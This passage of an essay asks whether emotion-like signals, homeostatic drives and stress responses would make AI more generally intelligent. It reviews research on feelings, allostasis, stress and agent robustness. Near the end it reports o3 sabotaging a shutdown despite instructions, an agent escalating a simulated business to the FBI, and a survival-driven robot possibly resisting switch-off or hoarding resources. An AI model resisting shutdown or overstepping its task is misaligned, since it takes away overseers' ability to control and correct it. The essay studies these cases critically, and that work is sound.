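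None of this shows that emotion-like representations make a model more general. The experiments changed models' preferences and honesty, not how well they learned new tasks. Researchers could test for an effect on learning by suppressing the good–bad direction while a model plays unfamiliar games, to see whether it needs more moves to learn the rules.

### Function and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for emotions that guide behaviour, and take no position on whether the model feels anything. They note that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors also represent the feelings of the user and of fictional characters.

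In Damasio's hypothesis, somatic markers can guide a decision without the person noticing them, so conscious feeling isn't necessary for every good decision. This means we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model feels anything. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering they had applied, without telling the model what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one of those turns, it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. It may have learned that sentence in training, and a system could learn to remove a harmful signal without feeling it.

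## Stress, self-regulation and recovery from disruption

Damasio thinks people have feelings because their bodies can fail. Someone who gets too cold or too thirsty will die, but discomfort usually makes them act well before that. A language model doesn't face this risk, because a wrong answer doesn't use up anything it needs to keep running. Some researchers think a machine whose survival is never at risk can't become generally intelligent. Another theory is that human thought is flexible because of the way people handle stress.

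### How a body copes with change

Homeostasis keeps bodily conditions such as temperature and blood sugar close to a target, or set point. In its simplest form it works like a thermostat, which acts only after the room has cooled. Allostasis adds prediction. For example, the body releases insulin before a meal begins to prepare for the incoming sugar.

A threat sets off the stress response, which speeds up the heart and sends fuel to the brain and muscles. According to the psychologist Richard Lazarus, people become stressed when they judge that a problem exceeds their means of coping. They may judge a problem to be more or less manageable than it is, and it may not have happened yet. Allostatic load is the damage done by a stress response that comes on too often or doesn't switch off. A nurse who spends a year expecting to lose her job may build up a lot of it, even if she keeps the job.

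Stress-resilience is the capacity to keep functioning under stress, or to recover afterwards. It is common in people. *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis* (2025) cites estimates that as many as 70% of people experience a traumatic event, while about 8% develop post-traumatic stress disorder at some point in their lives.

### Intelligence as a way of staying alive

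In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They want machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves. Such a machine might have a soft skin full of sensors, so it could detect a cut and would have a reason to repair it. They predict that such a robot would invent its own ways of dealing with new dangers, so engineers wouldn't have to program a response to each one (*A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Science News).

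Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers. Many of the editors believe that human intelligence is so general because people have to keep themselves alive in changing and often hostile conditions, and that living things set their own goals as part of staying alive. The editors therefore ask of one project, which evolved small networks to find food and balance a pole, how a system that learns tasks assigned to it could ever become an AGI.

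The need to survive is not enough for general intelligence. *How higher goals are constructed and collapse under stress* (Goekoop and de Kleijn, 2021) describes how woodlice avoid drying out. They run almost constantly until they reach somewhere damp, then stop. This keeps them alive without much thought, so the need to survive can't by itself explain why people are so much more general than woodlice.

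A machine may not need such a stake, even though human intelligence evolved to serve one. Natural selection had no other way to produce intelligence, but engineers can train a network on text or reward it for solving problems.

The argument about goals is stronger, though it depends on what a general intelligence has to do. An accountant can do excellent work on goals that her clients set. GPT-6 Astra was told to win each ARC-AGI-3 game but had to discover for itself what counted as winning. Choosing which projects are worth years of effort is harder, and there is less evidence that machines can do it. But it isn't obvious that a wish to stay switched on would help with that choice.

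### A network that can damage its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the idea on a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate (how far each example moves its weights), and 5 to 9 could raise it. Every hundred images, the program tried the change on a copy of the network and accepted it only if the copy then did better on recent images.

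To make the task harder, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After one swap, for example, the network had to label every 0 as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. At the most extreme setting, with a swap every hundred images, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. With no swaps, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate.

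The result shows that a network benefits from adjusting its learning rate when the world keeps changing, but it is much weaker evidence that the network benefits from being vulnerable. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose rate never changed and one whose rate drifted at random. They didn't include a network that tried a higher and a lower rate every hundred images and kept whichever worked best. Such a network might do just as well without being vulnerable.

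Another problem is that, in their published pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer, whereas this network would get the effects of coffee. They also tested their method on only two simple sets of images and didn't compare it with Adam, a standard method that adapts the size of each weight's updates.

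### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a more precise account of how bodily needs could guide learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In their theory, the reward comes from the state of the body. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive:

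reward = drive before − drive after

Their formula for drive covers any number of bodily variables and has two adjustable parameters. For body temperature alone, one suitable choice of parameters gives

drive = (37 − temperature)²

Suppose an animal's temperature is 35 °C, so its drive is 2² = 4. It moves into the sun and warms up to 36 °C, which reduces its drive to 1. The reward is 4 − 1 = 3. If it had started at 34 °C, the same one-degree rise would have given a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, so warmth is more rewarding to a colder animal. At 37 °C, one more degree would give a reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which is a punishment. The animal can then learn from these rewards in the usual way, for example with a value function.

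The theory also gives a reason to prefer earlier rewards. Compare two animals that both start at 35 °C and end at 36 °C:

| Temperature over two steps | Rewards | Plain total | Total with later rewards discounted by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 → 36 → 36 | 3, then 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 35 → 34 → 36 | −5, then 8 | 3 | −5 + 0.9 × 8 = 2.2 |

Without discounting, the second animal scores the same as the first, even though it got dangerously cold on the way. Any detour, however extreme, would score the same as long as the animal ended at the same temperature. With discounting, the direct route scores higher.

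Keramati and Gutkin also used the theory to explain how animals prepare for a disturbance. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In an earlier experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated learner with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

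This explains well why an animal wants food more when it is hungry, but not how it finds food in a place it has never been, which requires generality. It also doesn't give a machine goals of its own in any deep sense, because the programmer chooses the set points, although animals don't choose theirs either.

### An agent with two needs

A body has to balance several needs at once. Going to drink, for example, may mean leaving the only warm place. The editorial by Markose and colleagues highlights a simulated agent that faced this problem. Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, placed the agent in a square arena with water in one corner and a warm area that shrank over time. The agent steadily lost heat whenever it was outside the warm area and hydration whenever it was away from the water.

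Two groups of simulated neurons, one for warmth and one for water, each grew more active as its need became urgent, and each suppressed the other. The more active group largely determined where the agent went, which prevented the agent from dithering halfway between warmth and water.

Over 50 runs, the agent closely followed the retreating edge of the warm area and didn't neglect either need. But it got worse at keeping both needs satisfied as the warm area shrank, because it had to travel further. In a third study, Guerrero Rosado and colleagues briefly suppressed both groups of neurons whenever the agent satisfied a need, which helped it keep both needs satisfied. Without this suppression, the old drive seems to have persisted after the need was satisfied.

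The agent is a neat model of setting priorities, but we can learn little from it about general intelligence. It didn't learn anything, and it had the same two needs throughout. Its designers chose arbitrary growth rates for those needs, and they left the part of allostasis that involves learning to predict trouble for later work.

### Stress as the source of flexible thought

Cummins, in *Do the Origins of Biological General Intelligence Lie in an Adaptation*, starts from a drawback of intelligence, which is that an animal able to imagine next winter can also worry about it. Better foresight lets it solve more problems in advance, but also reveals more that it can't solve, and these keep its stress response active. Past a certain point, the harm from the extra allostatic load could outweigh the benefit of foresight.

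Cummins proposes that a chance mutation in early human ancestors eased this problem. In his theory, part of the primate brain compares the animal's goals with its actual situation and can trigger a stress response if they don't match. The mutation made this late trigger slightly harder to set off. When it wasn't set off, the brain processed this as a sign that the animal was in control, even in some cases where it wasn't.

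Suppose an early human is planning for a drought and can't see where water will come from. Her goal is to have water, the evidence is that she won't, and a third signal now indicates that the situation is under control. Her brain might reconcile the three by changing the goal, and move the group instead of waiting for rain. It might combine old memories into a new plan, such as storing water in ostrich eggs. Or it might settle on the false belief that the rains will come, which at least reduces her stress. Cummins thinks this search for a sense of control became flexible human intelligence, which he calls buffer intelligence because it stands between the animal and its environment.

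The theory is ingenious, but Cummins presents no experiment or simulation to support it. Both the comparing part of the brain and the mutation are hypothetical. The weakest step is from a false sense of control to useful new ideas. An animal that wrongly believes it is in control might stop looking for water. Cummins replies that evolution would have weeded out the worst errors, but that would be true of almost any mechanism.

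Even if Cummins is right about human ancestors, a machine could do without the mechanism. He lists logic, random variation and a kind of structured chaos as other possible sources of flexibility. Machines also don't have the problem he starts from, since a chess program can consider a million lost positions without the stress that can damage a human heart.

### What stress does to people's choices

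Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, found that stressed people adapted less well than unstressed people when circumstances changed, which is evidence against the idea that stress itself makes thinking more flexible. They had students hold a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and filmed them. A control group used warm water with no one watching.

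Twenty minutes later, the students learned to choose between symbols on a screen. Some symbols often delivered a sip of chocolate milk, and others a sip of orange juice. Both groups learned equally well. Then each student ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, and went back to the symbols, which no longer delivered milk or juice.

A student who is full of oranges has no reason to choose the symbol for orange juice. The control group stopped favouring the symbol for the food they were sick of, but the stressed group kept choosing it. Afterwards, 58% of the control group could say which symbols led to which drinks, compared with 28% of the stressed group. The stressed students had apparently learned which symbols to choose without learning as much about what those choices led to.

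The analysis covered only 60 people, and the stress hormone cortisol was still high in the stressed group after training, so it could have affected how they learned, how they chose later, or both. In a later review, *Stress and multiple memory systems*, Schwabe and Wolf (2013) argue that the shift towards habit is generally adaptive. A habit takes little attention, which is useful in an emergency if the old response still works. Goekoop and de Kleijn predict a similar shift on a larger scale, in which people under severe, prolonged stress lose their long-term and social goals first and fall back on immediate ones that concern themselves.

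This counts against the idea that simply putting a machine under stress would make it more flexible. It doesn't refute Cummins, who thinks flexibility came from a mutation that held back the stress response.

### Control, and the inverted U

A stressful experience can also leave an animal better able to cope with the next one. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews half a century of experiments on this. In the standard experiment, one rat can stop an electric shock to its tail by turning a wheel. A second rat has a wheel that does nothing, and its shocks end when the first rat's do. A third gets no shocks.

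The second rat is later unusually fearful and slow to escape shocks, even when escape is easy. The first rat behaves much like the one that had no shocks, and it is also protected against later stress. Adolescent rats that had controlled their shocks were still protected against uncontrollable ones 56 days later, as adults. Control over shocks also protected rats from the effects of losing fights a week later, even though different experimenters ran that part on another floor of the building.

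Maier and Seligman first thought that rats became helpless after shocks they couldn't stop because they had learned that nothing they did made any difference. They now think that passivity and fear are the default result of prolonged shock, and that rats that can stop the shocks by turning a wheel learn that they have control. This learning depends on the prefrontal cortex. When researchers silenced that area, rats still learned to turn the wheel, but being able to stop the shocks no longer protected them from becoming passive and fearful. Activating the area during uncontrollable shocks protected rats too.

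This is transfer between dissimilar situations, which is rare in the studies of people. The rats carried over the ability to keep functioning, but they didn't become better at unrelated tasks. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but control didn't protect them unless researchers blocked some of the effects of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Without that block, they seem to have learned to turn the wheel as a habit.

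*Perceived control as a resilience factor* cites evidence that people with a greater sense of control have less depression, smaller cortisol responses to social stress, and longer lives. Good health may partly cause the sense of control, since healthy people have more control over their lives.

Many textbooks offer a simpler rule, that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. They usually trace it to a 1908 experiment that only partly supports it. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the lighter of two passages by shocking them for mistakes. They measured how quickly the mice learned but didn't measure arousal. Medium shocks worked best when the passages were hard to tell apart. When the difference was obvious, there was no inverted U, and the mice learned faster the stronger the shock.

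The workplace evidence for an inverted U is no better. In 2003 Lori Muse, Stanley Harris and Hubert Feild reviewed studies of stress and job performance, and found that far more of them reported a steady decline in performance as stress rose than an inverted U. They argued that the theory still hadn't had a fair test, partly because few studies included people with too little stress. Some laboratory results fit the theory loosely. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* describes an experiment in which people got better at naming the ink colours of conflicting colour words after moderate, controllable stress, and worse after extreme or uncontrollable stress. If control matters as much as intensity, a single curve can't describe how stress affects performance.

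### Machines that recover without a stake

Engineers have made machines robust in ways that have nothing to do with survival. The simplest is to save the machine's state regularly and restart from the last good copy after a fault. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, 419 unexpected faults interrupted training in 54 days. Training still ran usefully more than 90% of the time and needed significant human intervention only three times.

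That method works for faults the engineers expected, but Man and Damasio are more interested in unexpected ones. To prepare for these, developers often vary the training conditions widely, as Figure did for its whole-body controller. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, constantly changing the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. In one simulated test, the researchers wiped the network's short-term memory or changed the physics partway through. The network slowed down at first, then returned to about its previous speed, although its weights never changed.

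Simple rules can also help. The editorial by Markose and colleagues describes a study in which people hunted for treasure in a virtual world under time pressure and in fog, with only their score at stake. Robots that used the people's best rules of thumb coped well with unexpected bad conditions where standard optimisation methods failed to finish the search.

Language-model agents face a different problem on long jobs, because a single mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors is 90% (0.999^100). Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than a modest gain in skill.

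Early agents were bad at recovering from disruption. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, more than the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with $476. In one run, it wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived, failed to restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

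Every model tested had some runs that went wrong like this, and the models rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model ran out of room for its history, so a full memory didn't seem to be the cause.

In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found one likely reason. They had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier ones. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because a page of wrong sums is usually followed by more wrong sums. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Starting afresh may also help. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, most of an agent's bad habit disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

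Later agents have done better. Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a simulated year and includes late deliveries and suppliers that are dishonest or go out of business. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $5,478, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. OpenAI's coding agents also improved between March and October 2026, completing a much larger share of research tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Few tasks that long go smoothly throughout, so the agents must have got better at dealing with setbacks.

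Developers achieved all this without giving the models a stake in their own survival, which is strong evidence that robustness doesn't require one. A stake might still reduce the training needed to learn recovery, or help with disturbances far outside the training range. Nobody seems to have compared otherwise identical agents with and without a stake on faults new to both.

### A machine that wants to keep running

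*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* warns that re-creating an organism's dependence on its environment may not be feasible, and that if it is, the result may not be controllable or advantageous. A robot that values its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off. It might also hoard electricity or spare parts in case of shortages.

Machines without a built-in survival drive can have a milder version of this problem, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody interrupts it. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown would come partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions to allow it. It may only have been trying to finish the problems. If so, developers could in principle fix this by changing what they reward in training. The problem would be harder to fix in a machine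 designed to put its own survival first.

One advantage of homeostatic goals is that they can be satisfied. An agent that maximises a score can always gain by scoring higher, but an agent at its set point gains nothing from going past it. It would therefore have less reason to acquire more resources now, though it would still have a reason to protect its future supply.

Man and Damasio propose to make such robots safe by giving them empathy. Science News sums up their rules for robots as "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and reports that they want an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, this would mean adding other people's distance from their set points to the robot's own drive. The robot would then have a reason to help a person who was cold. But whether it let someone switch it off would depend on how heavily its designers had weighted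 that person's needs against its own, and on whether it had judged those needs correctly.
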